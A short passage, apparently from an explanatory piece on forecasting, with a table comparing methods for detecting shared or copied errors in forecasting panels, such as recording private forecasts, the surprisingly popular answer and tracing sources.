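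Professional forecasters have already heard the popular story, so repeating it to them may have no effect. The group that reads a rival account of the same figures is therefore more informative.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record forecasts before sharing | Copying within the panel | Stories and data the forecasters already had in common | A private forecast before sharing and another after |
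| Predict the others' average | Too much weight on public information | Errors that everyone makes and expects everyone else to make | Two numbers per person and a large panel |
| Surprisingly popular answer | A wrong majority, if some doubters know they are outnumbered | A wrong answer that nobody doubts | A vote and a prediction of the vote, from people who know the subject |
| Trace the sources | Many forecasts resting on the same evidence | Shared rules for reading evidence, and sources cited but not used | A list of sources for every forecast |
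| Divide the evidence | Agreement that doesn't depend on what each forecaster read | Whether a story or some other shared habit is responsible | Control over what each forecaster reads, and evidence that is worth having |
| Weight by skill and error correlation | Shared errors from any cause | The cause, and any error that is new this time | A long record of resolved forecasts |
| Change the evidence or the telling | A shared story | In people, effects too small for the size of the panel | Many runs of a model, or large random groups of people |
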